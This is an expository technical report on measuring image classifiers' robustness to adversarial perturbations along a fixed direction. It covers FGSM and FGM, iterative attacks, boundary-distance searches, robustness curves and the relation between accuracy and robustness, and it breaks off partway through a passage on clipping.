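# Measuring a classifier's robustness to fixed-direction adversarial perturbations

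## Classifiers, perturbations and what it means to fix a direction

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. For example, it might predict "cat" or "dog" from the pixels of a photograph. Its adversarial robustness is the degree to which its predictions survive small changes chosen to cause mistakes. Researchers took up the subject after Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that neural networks misclassify images almost indistinguishable from ones they classify correctly. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions, and used that idea to derive an attack with a one-line formula. Many later attacks are variations on it.

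Measuring robustness completely would require checking every small change to an input, which is infeasible for networks of practical size. It takes less computation to pick one direction, move the input along it, and record the distance at which the prediction changes. This distance is the only unknown, whereas the full problem has as many unknowns as the input has numbers. But the result depends on how one chooses the direction and measures distance. Papers differ on both, sometimes while using the same terms.

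### Scores, gaps and gradients

An input x is a list of d numbers. Standard models for the ImageNet photograph collection accept colour images no smaller than 224 pixels on a side, and for an image of that size d is 150,528. A classifier f turns x into C scores, one per class, and predicts the class with the highest score. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, defines a classifier this way.

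The gap is the predicted class's score minus a rival class's score. A classifier with C classes has C − 1 gaps at each input, all of them positive, and the prediction changes when any one of them falls below zero. Some papers use losses instead of scores, so the predicted class is the one with the lowest loss. *An Explainable Adversarial Robustness Metric for Deep Learning Neural Networks* (Agarwal, Dong and colleagues, 2018) does this and subtracts the predicted class's loss from the rival's, which gives the same gap.

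The gradient of a function at x is the list of its d slopes, one per input number. Each slope is how fast the function rises as that number alone increases. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, computes all d slopes in one backward pass. Attackers mostly use the gradient of the cross-entropy loss J(x, y), which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the true class y. For a correctly classified input, this gradient equals minus the sum of the gap gradients, each weighted by the probability of its rival class. Raising the loss therefore means shrinking the gaps, with the most weight on the gaps to the most probable rivals.

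Suppose a classifier gives a four-pixel image the scores cat 2.0, dog 1.4 and bird 0.3. The cat–dog gap is 0.6 and the cat–bird gap is 1.7. Suppose also that the classifier is linear, that the cat–dog gap has gradient (5, −3, 1, 1), and that the cat–bird gap does not depend on the pixels, so we can ignore bird. Raising the first pixel by 0.01 widens the cat–dog gap by 0.05, and raising the second by 0.01 narrows it by 0.03. An attacker who wants the answer "dog" should therefore lower pixels one, three and four and raise pixel two. The best proportions depend on how we measure the size of the perturbation.

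### Norms, budgets and error rates

A norm measures the size of a perturbation δ, the list of changes to the input. Two norms matter most here. The l2 norm, ‖δ‖₂, is the straight-line length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l-infinity norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest absolute change to any single input value. If a perturbation changes every pixel by 0.01, its l-infinity norm is 0.01 regardless of the image's size, but its l2 norm grows with the square root of the number of pixels.

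The perturbation budget, epsilon or ε, is the largest perturbation size that a test allows, measured in a stated norm. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of 32 × 32 colour images, Croce and colleagues use budgets of 8/255 in l-infinity (with pixel values from 0 to 1) and 0.5 in l2. The two budgets differ greatly. A perturbation that changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image by 8/255 has an l2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the l2 budget, so an epsilon means little without its norm.

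Validation accuracy is the share of unperturbed held-out inputs that the classifier gets right. Adversarial error is the share of inputs it gets wrong under a given attack and budget, including those it already got wrong without the attack. If a classifier misclassifies 5 of 100 images and the attack makes it misclassify 20 of the other 95, its adversarial error is 25%.

Croce and colleagues define robust accuracy as the share of inputs that a classifier labels correctly under every allowed perturbation. Computing it exactly is NP-hard in general, even for networks with a single layer, so in practice researchers use an attack to get an upper bound on it. The adversarial error under any one attack is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case error, since a stronger attack may exist that nobody has found.

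### Separating the direction from the length

Any perturbed input can be written as

x + t v

where v is a direction and t ≥ 0 says how far to go along it. The choice of v and the choice of t are different decisions, and an attack may make them in quite different ways.

Once v is fixed, the natural quantity to measure is the boundary distance, which is the shortest distance from x along v at which the predicted class changes. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) define it this way for a v of unit length in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*. They choose v in several ways, pointing it at the nearest test image of another class, an adversarial example that an attack has already found, or a random point that the classifier puts in a different class. The smallest boundary distance over all directions is the minimum adversarial distance. The distance along any single v is at least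 this large, so measuring along one direction can overestimate the classifier's robustness at x but can't underestimate it.

Attacks fall into three regimes according to what happens to v.

An attacker may compute v once for each input and then vary only t, as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and the fast gradient method (FGM) do. Agarwal and colleagues call such attacks "fix-directional" and write the perturbation as ε times a vector that does not change as ε grows. The gradient attacks in the software library Foolbox also fix the direction. According to Foolbox's *Gradient-based attacks*, they increase the magnitude step by step until the model misclassifies the input.

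An attacker may instead recompute v after every small step, as in the basic iterative method (BIM) and projected gradient descent (PGD), or look for a universal direction, which is a single v that works on every input.

The phrase "fixed direction" could describe either the first regime or the last. In this report, a fixed-direction attack computes a direction for each input and then varies only the distance. A direction shared by all inputs is called a universal direction, and an attack that recomputes its direction is called a changing-direction attack. Agarwal and colleagues also describe their direction as "input-wise". Two photographs of cats will generally give different FGSM directions, each requiring its own backward pass, and success on one photograph is no evidence that the same v would fool the classifier on the other.

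### Where FGSM and FGM come from

Both methods answer the same question: with a budget of ε, which perturbation raises the loss most? For a deep network nobody can solve that directly. But near x the loss is roughly a straight-line function of the perturbation,

J(x + δ, y) ≈ J(x, y) + g · δ,

where g is the loss gradient at x and g · δ is the sum of the products gᵢδᵢ. The first term does not depend on δ, so the task is to make g · δ as large as possible within the budget. The solution depends on the norm.

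Under an l-infinity budget each δᵢ may lie anywhere between −ε and ε, independently of the others. The best choice for each number is the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss, so δᵢ = ε sign(gᵢ). That is FGSM:

x_adv = x + ε sign(∇J(x, y))

The predicted rise in loss is ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute slopes. A pixel with a tiny slope changes as much as a pixel with a huge one, because this norm limits only the largest change, so changing one pixel doesn't reduce how much the others can change.

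Under an l2 budget the pixels compete for a shared allowance. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that g · δ is at most ‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂, with equality only when δ points along g. The best perturbation is the gradient itself, rescaled to length ε, and that is FGM:

x_adv = x + ε ∇J(x, y) / ‖∇J(x, y)‖₂

The predicted rise is ε‖g‖₂. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) give both formulas with their norm bounds in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, and *A New Type of Adversarial Examples* (2025) still uses the same form. Tramèr and colleagues apply the normalised gradient to l_p norms generally, which is slightly too broad. Under an l1 budget, which limits the sum of the absolute changes, the linear argument implies changing only the pixel with the steepest slope.

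Goodfellow and colleagues point out that FGSM is exact for logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, meaning that no perturbation within the l-infinity limit does more damage. They trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a collection of small greyscale digits. It misclassified 1.6% of clean digits and 99% of FGSM digits with ε = 0.25. They also explain why high-dimensional inputs make a model so vulnerable. If the weights of a linear model with n inputs have average magnitude m, an l-infinity perturbation of size ε can shift its output by ε·m·n, so the shift grows with n while the size of the perturbation does not. On deep networks, FGSM's straight-line approximation is good only close to the original input. Dong and colleagues warn that it may fail when the distortion is large, which is one reason a classifier can pass an FGSM test without being robust.

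Subtracting from a pixel already at 0 has no effect, because the result must remain a valid image and clipping restores the 0. The displacement that reaches the classifier then no longer points along v. This affects MNIST most, because nearly all its pixels are close to 0 or 1.

### Is FGM the stronger attack?

Agarwal and colleagues argue that the gradient gives the most effective direction and that FGSM is weaker because the sign operator turns the perturbation away from that direction. They tested thirteen pairings of network and dataset at four noise levels each, and FGM produced a higher adversarial error than FGSM in all 52 comparisons. Three of the thirteen pairings serve as examples, with lower and higher noise levels of 0.05 and 0.2 for MNIST and about 0.0012 and 0.0029 for the other two datasets.

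| Network and dataset | FGSM, lower noise | FGM, lower noise | FGSM, higher noise | FGM, higher noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 5.62% | 20.24% | 45.41% | 48.30% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 12.99% | 18.52% | 26.98% | 33.83% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 59.61% | 66.62% | 79.21% | 81.04% |

The derivation above shows what is missing from the claim, namely a norm. At equal l2 length the gradient is the best direction. At equal l-infinity size its sign is. The four-pixel image makes this concrete. The attacker needs to close a gap of 0.6, either by moving against the gap's gradient (5, −3, 1, 1) or by moving against its sign (1, −1, 1, 1):

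| Direction | Distance to the boundary in l2 | Distance to the boundary in l-infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Against the gradient | 0.100 | 0.083 |
| Against its sign | 0.120 | 0.060 |

With an l2 budget of 0.11, only the gradient direction turns the cat into a dog. With an l-infinity budget of 0.07, only the sign direction does. Neither attack is stronger without qualification, on this classifier or any other. (The table also gives this image's minimum adversarial distance in each norm, 0.100 and 0.060, because for a linear classifier the optimal direction leads straight to the nearest error.)

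The two penalties are very unequal on large images. If the entries of a gradient look like draws from a bell curve, the sign direction achieves about 80% of the gradient's effect at equal l2 length. Under the same assumption, on an input of 150,528 numbers, the gradient direction achieves a little over a quarter of the effect of its sign at equal l-infinity size, because the few largest entries reach or approach the limit while most pixels change much less. Real gradients don't fit a bell curve this neatly, so these figures are only a guide, but they suggest that the choice of norm matters more to FGM than to FGSM.

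Agarwal and colleagues define FGM as the raw gradient multiplied by ε, with no normalisation, so the formula does not fix the size of the step in either norm, and it is unclear which comparison they ran. *Adversarial Examples*, a 2017 survey, calls this version the Fast Gradient Value method and notes that it puts no constraint on individual pixels and can produce larger local differences. Agarwal and colleagues may have scaled the gradient so that its root-mean-square change per pixel matched FGSM's. The two perturbations would then have equal l2 length, and the linear argument would predict FGM's win in every comparison. They probably did not match the largest change per pixel, since that comparison ought to favour FGSM, at least at small noise levels. So the measurements may well be sound, but they do not support a ranking for the l-infinity budgets under which people normally use FGSM.

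A raw gradient is also typically very short where the classifier is very confident in the true class, because the weights on the rival classes in the loss gradient add up to one minus that class's probability. If every gradient is multiplied by the same ε, these inputs barely move. The length of v does not affect the boundary distance along v, provided that distance is measured in a stated norm, because rescaling v changes the value of t at which the prediction flips but not the point where it flips.

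Attack names also vary. This report follows Foolbox in using "FGM" for the l2 attack and "FGSM" for the l-infinity attack. *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness* (2023) instead uses "FGM" for a family of attacks, one for each norm. It describes FGM as weak by modern standards but still highly effective against models without robust training.

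### Recomputing the direction

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced the basic iterative method as a direct extension of FGSM. Starting from x₀ = x, the attacker repeats

xₙ₊₁ = Clip( xₙ + α sign(∇J(xₙ, y)) )

with a small step α. The clipping keeps every pixel within ε of its original value and inside the valid range. What makes this a changing-direction attack is the point at which the attacker takes the gradient: at xₙ, the current position, and not at x. Kurakin and colleagues moved each pixel by 1 on the 0–255 scale per step, and for a budget of 8 their rule gives 10 steps. Other papers call the method IGSM or I-FGSM. FGSM is the special case with one step of size ε, as *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) points out.

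Projected gradient descent has nearly the same formula. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

xₙ₊₁ = Π( xₙ + α sign(∇J(xₙ, y)) )

where Π, the projection, returns the nearest point within the allowed set. For an l-infinity budget that is just clipping again. For an l2 budget the attacker steps along the normalised gradient instead of its sign, and the projection shortens any displacement longer than ε. (The "descent" in the name is descent on the negative of the loss, that is, a climb on the loss.) In practice the difference from BIM lies in the starting point. Mądry and colleagues start PGD from random points within the budget and repeat it many times, to explore more of the loss surface. A run that starts at a random point does not even begin at x, so no single line through x describes its path.

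Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) make the same distinction between the regimes in *A Geometrical Approach to Evaluate the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*. A one-step attack varies only the length of the perturbation, while each step of a multi-step attack such as BIM changes both its length and its direction. They add that the extra directions reveal more of the local curvature. The three regimes differ only because of this curvature, that is, only to the extent that the gradient changes direction as the input moves or from one input to the next. In a two-class linear model, the loss gradient always points along the same weight vector, so BIM would recompute the same direction at each step and follow the FGSM line in small pieces. Every input of a given class would also share that direction, so the FGSM direction for one image of a 3 would be a universal direction for all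 3s.

An evaluator can also combine the two approaches by running a changing-direction attack such as PGD, taking the direction from x to the point x* where the attack ends, and measuring the boundary distance along that line. This is still a fixed-direction measurement, with a better-informed choice of v, but it requires the many gradient computations that FGSM and FGM were designed to avoid. Tramèr and colleagues also construct their adversarial directions by subtracting x from an adversarial example and rescaling to unit length, though the attack they ran first on their differentiable models was FGM.

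## What validation accuracy leaves out

Validation accuracy measures how many inputs lie on the correct side of a classifier's decision boundary, but not how far from the boundary they lie. Two classifiers can therefore have the same accuracy even if one of them fails under much smaller changes to its inputs.

Suppose six photographs differ only in brightness. Three night photographs have brightness 1, 2 and 3, and three day photographs have brightness 7, 8 and 9. The midpoint classifier answers "day" above a brightness of 5, and the edge classifier answers "day" above 3.1. Both get all six right, but their boundary distances are quite different:

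| Brightness of the photograph | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the midpoint classifier's boundary | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Distance to the edge classifier's boundary | 2.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.9 |

Brightening the third photograph by 0.2 fools the edge classifier, while no change smaller than 2 fools the midpoint classifier on any photograph. A larger validation set wouldn't reveal this difference if its photographs had the same six brightness values. The two classifiers disagree only on photographs with brightness between 3.1 and 5, and this collection has none.

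The average distance is also the same for both classifiers, at 3, because moving the boundary towards the three night photographs reduces their distances by as much as it increases those of the other three. The edge classifier is fragile because a few of its distances are very small.

### Error rates of thirteen networks

Real networks show the same thing, including the thirteen that Agarwal and colleagues attacked with FGSM and FGM. On MNIST they used LeNet (a small convolutional network) and two plain three-layer networks, MLP1 and MLP2, with 100 and 200 neurons per layer. They trained three networks of different common designs on each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and took four pre-trained ImageNet networks from the PyTorch library. The noise levels were 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2 on MNIST, and 0.3/256, 0.4/256, 0.5/256 and 0.75/256 on the other datasets. Even 0.75/256 is less than one grey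 level of an ordinary 8-bit image, and less than a tenth of the l-infinity budget that RobustBench uses for CIFAR. The table gives the percentage error rates without attack and at the smallest and largest noise levels.

| Dataset | Network | Validation | FGSM, smallest | FGSM, largest | FGM, smallest | FGM, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | MLP1 | 2.61 | 17.46 | 70.48 | 40.63 | 72.06 |
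| MNIST | MLP2 | 2.13 | 12.11 | 62.07 | 28.62 | 63.35 |
| MNIST | LeNet | 0.77 | 5.62 | 45.41 | 20.24 | 48.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-40 | 5.18 | 19.93 | 43.46 | 27.64 | 48.57 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 4.51 | 12.99 | 26.98 | 18.52 | 33.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-13 | 5.90 | 13.26 | 26.75 | 18.24 | 36.45 |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-40 | 24.22 | 49.66 | 73.64 | 58.18 | 78.88 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 21.24 | 40.82 | 60.20 | 47.19 | 65.49 |
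| CIFAR-100 | VGG-13 | 29.15 | 42.32 | 57.62 | 47.84 | 64.83 |
| ImageNet | VGG-19 | 25.78 | 79.26 | 93.52 | 86.83 | 94.35 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 21.69 | 59.61 | 79.21 | 66.62 | 81.04 |
| ImageNet | DenseNet-161 | 22.86 | 64.80 | 84.81 | 70.63 | 85.23 |
| ImageNet | Inception-v3 | 22.65 | 57.28 | 70.58 | 64.40 | 73.95 |

On ImageNet, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-161 differ by 0.21 points in validation error but by 11 points in error under the largest FGM noise. The two networks are also 14 points apart under FGSM, so FGM's unnormalised step does not explain the gap. On CIFAR-100, VGG-13 has the highest validation error of the three networks but the lowest error under the largest noise with both attacks.

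To see how general this is, one can group the results by dataset and attack, which gives eight groups, and check whether validation error ranks the networks in each group in the same order as error under the largest noise. It does in two groups, both on MNIST, which is only slightly better than the roughly one group that guessing would match. Validation error looks better when networks are compared in pairs. It picks the network with the lower error under the largest noise in 21 of 30 pairs, where guessing would get 15. The evidence is also weaker than eight groups would suggest, because FGSM and FGM attack the same trained networks.

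Error at the smallest noise ranks the networks correctly in both MNIST groups and both ImageNet groups, and it orders 26 of the 30 pairs correctly overall. In the other four pairs, all on CIFAR, ResNet-18 and VGG-13 swap places. Agarwal and colleagues cite such swaps as evidence that error at a low noise level is a poor measure of robustness, and as an argument for their own skewness score. The swaps are weak evidence for this, because the two networks' final errors are within 2.7 percentage points of each other in every case. On CIFAR-10 under FGSM the final difference is 0.23 points, or 23 of the 10,000 test images, and retraining the networks might well reverse it.

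The swaps also have a simpler cause. Adversarial error includes validation error, which still makes up much of the total at a small budget. On CIFAR-100, VGG-13 starts almost 8 points behind ResNet-18, which hides how well it resists the attack. Among the images that each network classifies correctly without an attack, the smallest FGSM noise flips 19% of VGG-13's and 25% of ResNet-18's, so VGG-13 is already ahead at that noise level. Recomputing all the groups this way removes three of the four swaps, leaving only the one on CIFAR-10 under FGM. Error at low noise is therefore a better guide than it first appears, if one separates the mistakes the attack caused from those the network was already making.

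### From one budget to a curve

Like validation accuracy, a single adversarial error rate shows only how many inputs fall on each side of a threshold. It counts the inputs whose boundary distance is below ε, without distinguishing an input that flips at a hundredth of ε from one that flips just short of it, or one that survives narrowly from one that survives easily. Reporting the error rate for every budget ε fixes this. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed doing so as a replacement for "point-wise" measures, and also aimed to free the analysis from the choice of norm.

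Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, define the robustness-perturbation curve as

ρ(ε) = share of inputs whose minimum adversarial distance is greater than ε

where an input that the classifier already gets wrong has distance zero. At ε = 0 the curve gives ordinary accuracy. From there it can only fall, and it falls wherever some input reaches its boundary. Scionis and colleagues estimate the distances with minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, so the measured curve lies on or above the true one.

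For the six photographs, the number still classified correctly at each budget is:

| Budget | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint classifier | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Edge classifier | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The curves cross at a budget of 3, so testing only at 1.5 would favor the midpoint classifier and testing only at 4.5 would favor the edge classifier. There is good reason to ignore the result at 4.5, because a change of 4 turns a night photograph of brightness 3 into a day photograph of brightness 7, and a classifier should then change its answer. Croce and colleagues use budgets small enough that the true label should stay the same, and only the part of a curve within such budgets measures robustness as intended.

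*How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) proves that two classifiers with perfect accuracy can have curves that cross any number of times. For any two separate finite lists of budgets, there is a dataset on which the first classifier has the lower error at every budget in one list and the second classifier has the lower error at every budget in the other. The inputs in the proof are single numbers, as in the example above, so the crossings do not depend on high dimension or on anything specific to neural networks. The paper also describes two linear classifiers whose curves cross in l2 but not in l-infinity.

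ResNet-18 and VGG-13 provide a real example. These are the percentages of CIFAR-100 images that each network still classifies correctly under FGSM, from the error rates that Agarwal and colleagues report:

| Noise level | 0 | 0.3/256 | 0.4/256 | 0.5/256 | 0.75/256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 78.76 | 59.18 | 53.91 | 49.25 | 39.80 |
| VGG-13 | 70.85 | 57.68 | 53.56 | 49.92 | 42.38 |

The lead changes between 0.4/256 and 0.5/256. These are points on a fixed-direction curve, and the true curves may be much lower.

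Scionis and colleagues ranked modern robust models with AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of four attacks, and varied the perturbation budget from the one RobustBench uses. On CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by at least five places under l2. On ImageNet, all ten models moved by at least two places under l-infinity. Rank changes can exaggerate the budget's effect, because closely matched models swap places easily, as ResNet-18 and VGG-13 do. Still, these results suggest that a leaderboard's order depends a good deal on the chosen budget.

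Curves are harder to rank than single numbers, so Scionis and colleagues also propose a summary score. At each budget, they take the best robustness that any model in the pool achieves, which they call the defence frontier, and they score a model by its total gap to that frontier. This avoids choosing a single ε, but one still has to decide how much each budget should count. The midpoint and edge classifiers have the same area under their curves (the average distance, 3), so they would tie if one measured the gap as a plain area, even though most people would want the midpoint classifier.

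### Do accurate classifiers tend to be robust?

Accuracy and robustness may still usually go together. If they did so reliably enough, validation accuracy could substitute for a robustness test, despite toy counterexamples.

Early evidence pointed the other way. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, compared 18 ImageNet models from the years 2012 to 2017. For each image they searched for the smallest perturbation with which an iterative attack could force a randomly chosen wrong class. More accurate models tended to need smaller perturbations, and the relation seemed to follow a simple law:

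l-infinity distance ≈ 0.029 ln(validation error) + 0.062

Halving the validation error would thus reduce the distance by about 0.02. The formula gives a distance of about 0.038 for AlexNet, which has an error of 43%, and about 0.011 for NASNet, which has an error of 17%. Su and colleagues excluded misclassified images and found the same trend on the 327 images that all 18 models got right, so differences in starting error do not explain the trend.

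The law is weaker than it looks, though. Su and colleagues fitted it only to the six models on the Pareto frontier, those for which no other model was both more accurate and more robust. Selecting models this way guarantees a downward slope, with robustness falling as accuracy rises. Some models off the frontier did badly on both, such as a small MobileNet with 59% accuracy that was among the most vulnerable. The formula also gives a distance of zero at an accuracy of about 88%, but the best ImageNet accuracy listed in Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026) had passed 90% by 2020.

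In a much larger comparison, *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) tested 326 ImageNet models with FGSM and PGD and found the opposite, a positive rank correlation between accuracy and adversarial robustness. They measured robustness as accuracy under attack divided by accuracy without it, so the correlation does not arise merely because more accurate models start with more correct answers. They suggest that earlier studies contradict one another partly because they used fewer and older models.

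But the correlation holds across a varied collection, and particular changes to a model can move the two quantities in any combination. Hesse and colleagues give these averages for matched sets of models:

| Change | Accuracy | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised pre-training, then fine-tuning | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.16 → 0.24 |
| Longer training with a modern recipe ("A1") | 0.79 → 0.80 | 0.12 → 0.47 |
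| Adversarial training | 0.82 → 0.74 | 0.12 → 0.52 |
| More training data, for Transformers | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.21 → 0.17 |

The A1 recipe almost quadruples robustness while accuracy hardly moves. Hesse and colleagues believe that it pushes the decision boundaries further from the data, a change that accuracy does not measure. A gain this large without adversarial examples in the training data could also mean that the attacks work less well on these models. Hesse and colleagues report very similar conclusions with AutoAttack, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out for A1. The drop for Transformers, a family of networks built on attention, is only weakly significant.

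Among adversarially trained models, accuracy before an attack has a strong positive correlation with accuracy after it. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists 21 such models with their accuracy on the same 1,000 ImageNet images before and after AutoAttack with an l-infinity budget of 4/255. The rank correlation between the two accuracies works out at about 0.8. For someone choosing between two of these models without running an attack, the one with the higher accuracy would be the better choice.

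The exceptions are large, however. A Swin-B and an XCiT-M12 both classify 75.3% of the clean images correctly, but under attack the Swin-B's accuracy falls to 38.8% and the XCiT-M12's to 47.0%. A small ViT with 73.4% clean accuracy gets 49.5% under attack, nearly 11 points more than the Swin-B. With 1,000 images, the sampling error on each figure is about 1.5 points, so gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

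The relation between accuracy and robustness reverses again when the choice includes undefended models. Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of 186 models from RobustBench with that of undefended models. On ImageNet, the robust models were on average 8.5 points less accurate than undefended models of matching architecture. On CIFAR-100 the average gap was 17.5 points, but this figure is rougher because Bunzel had to use a related architecture as the baseline for most models. With exact matches only, the gap is 14 points. No robust model was as accurate as the best undefended one, so a buyer who chose by validation accuracy alone would reject every model trained to resist attack.

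How much clean accuracy adversarial training loses depends on the perturbation budget, and at small budgets the loss can be close to zero. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) reports results for ImageNet100, a 100-class version of ImageNet. A standard DenseNet-161 classified 83.30% of clean images correctly and 57.48% under attack with a budget of 0.25. (The norm is presumably l2, since a standard network would misclassify almost every image under an l-infinity change of a quarter of the pixel range.) After adversarial training at that budget, the same architecture scored 83.24% on clean images, a drop of 0.06 points, and 78.32% under attack, a gain of more than 20. The standard VGG-16 in the same comparison had 82.52% clean accuracy, close to both DenseNets, but only 41.36% under attack.

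Even if validation accuracy correlated perfectly with robustness across models, it would only rank classifiers, not identify the inputs on which a given classifier is fragile. Agarwal and colleagues consider identifying those inputs more important, partly because a network's robustness varies so much with the dataset. The largest FGSM noise gives ResNet-18 an error of 27% on CIFAR-10 and 60% on CIFAR-100. The edge classifier is right about both the photograph with brightness 3 and the one with brightness 9, but one is 0.1 from the boundary and the other is 5.9 from it, and only a measurement on each photograph can show this difference.

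## Finding the distance to an error along one line

The boundary distance along a unit vector v is the smallest positive t at which the prediction for x + t v changes. If the prediction never changes along the line, the distance is infinite. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, write this distance as a function of the direction, g(v), and also define a targeted version, in which the line must reach one particular wrong class. The targeted distance is at least as large as the untargeted one, because the line may pass through other wrong classes first.

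Once v is known, testing a value of t takes one forward pass and no gradient computation, but there are infinitely many values to test.

### Scanning and bisection

A scan tests the points at distances α, 2α, 3α and so on until the prediction changes. If it changes at the i-th point, the line crosses a boundary between (i − 1)α and iα. Halving the step roughly doubles the number of points to test, and a scan can miss any stretch of errors shorter than its step.

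Bisection starts from an interval whose near end has the original prediction and whose far end has a different one. It tests the midpoint, keeps the half whose ends have different predictions, and repeats. Ten tests shrink the interval by a factor of 1,024. Bisection needs a known error to use as the far end, and the change in prediction it finds may not be the one nearest the original input.

Suppose a classifier errs along some line at distances from 0.22 to 0.28, is right again up to 0.63, and errs everywhere beyond. We search up to a distance of 1 and want the answer to within 0.001.

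| Method | Forward passes | Distance found |
|---|---|---|
| Bisection between 0 and 1 | 11 | 0.63 |
| Scan in steps of 0.1, then bisection | 14 | 0.63 |
| Scan in steps of 0.05, then bisection | 11 | 0.22 |
| Scan in steps of 0.001 | 220 | 0.22 |

Bisection first tests 0.5, finds the original class there, and discards the half of the line that contains the nearest error. The coarse scan tests 0.2 and 0.3 and misses the errors between them. Every method in the table finds an actual error, so it can overestimate the distance to the nearest one but can't underestimate it by more than the tolerance.

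When they know nothing about a line, Cheng and colleagues scan it and then bisect. To make sure the scan ends, they suggest pointing v at an image of another class. *Sign-OPT* (2019) gives the same advice in a footnote, with a warning that binary search works only in a small local region. The scan is also faster than you would expect from the number of passes, because a graphics processor can test all its points in one batch, whereas each bisection step depends on the result of the previous one.

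### Searching along rays without gradients

The main users of these searches have been attackers who see only the predicted class, as with a commercial service that hides its scores. Researchers call this the hard-label setting. The attacker has no access to the gradient and usually can't estimate it from small changes to the input, because most of them leave the label unchanged.

Cheng and colleagues avoid this problem by minimising the boundary distance g(v) over directions, since it usually varies smoothly as the ray turns, even though the label jumps. They nudge v at random, measure the boundary distance again, and estimate the slope from the difference, averaging over 20 nudges before they turn the ray. A nudged ray meets the boundary at nearly the same distance as before, so they search from the previous distance, moving outwards or inwards by 1% at a time until they have an interval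 containing a crossing, and then bisect.

This method reached an average l2 distance of 6.98 against a ResNet-50 on ImageNet after about 71,000 queries, and 3.11 after about 237,000. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses the network's gradients, reached 1.94. The ray search also works on ensembles of decision trees, which have no gradients.

Later methods save queries by bisecting less. *Sign-OPT* checks only whether the boundary is closer or farther along a slightly changed ray than along the current one, which takes a single query at the current distance. Chen and Gu (2020), in *RayS*, consider only directions whose entries are all +1 or −1 before rescaling, like those FGSM uses. They flip the signs of whole blocks of pixels and keep a flip if it brings the boundary closer. Before bisecting a new ray, they test it at the shortest distance found so far and skip the ray if the classifier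 is still correct at that point.

Chen and Gu justify skipping such a ray by arguing that its boundary can only be farther away. This is true only if errors persist along a ray. If a ray passes through a short stretch of errors and is back in the original class by the test distance, its boundary may be nearer, but the check discards it. This is another way the search can overestimate the distance to an error. The overestimate matters less to an attacker, who only misses an opportunity, since every error the search finds is real.

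ADBA, a successor of RayS, carries a similar risk. According to *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), ADBA tests two candidate rays at the same gradually shrinking distance and chooses the one that still gives an error when the other no longer does. Liu and colleagues keep the sign-flipping search but choose the starting direction from the image's frequency statistics, which requires no queries. They also argue that, given enough queries, sign-flipping searches approach the sign of the loss gradient. If so, an attacker who sees only labels can eventually recover something like the FGSM direction.

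Hard-label attacks include ray search and boundary search, which *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) contrasts. In boundary search, the attacker starts from a large perturbation and moves along the decision boundary towards the original image. Ray search had attracted less interest because it had not used fewer queries. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) still uses it, seeking the ray with the shortest distance to an error. *GuidedRay* (2026) counts a sign direction as adversarial if any distance along it gives an error, even if the error doesn't persist at larger distances.

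### How clipping bends the line

Clipping holds a pixel at 0 or 1, the limits of its valid range, while the others keep changing. The path through x therefore starts out straight and bends each time a pixel reaches a limit.

If two pixels start at 0.9 and 0.5 and rise at the same rate, the first is clipped at 1 after a rise of 0.1. When the second has risen by 0.4, the image is (1, 0.9), which is an l2 distance of 0.41 from the start. A search that reports t as the distance would report 0.57, the distance without clipping.

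Rauber and Bethge (2020), in *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling*, show how to correct for this exactly. If the perturbation is ηδ and pixel i has room rᵢ before it reaches its limit, then

‖clip(x + ηδ) − x‖ₚᵖ = Σ min( ηᵖ|δᵢ|ᵖ, rᵢᵖ )

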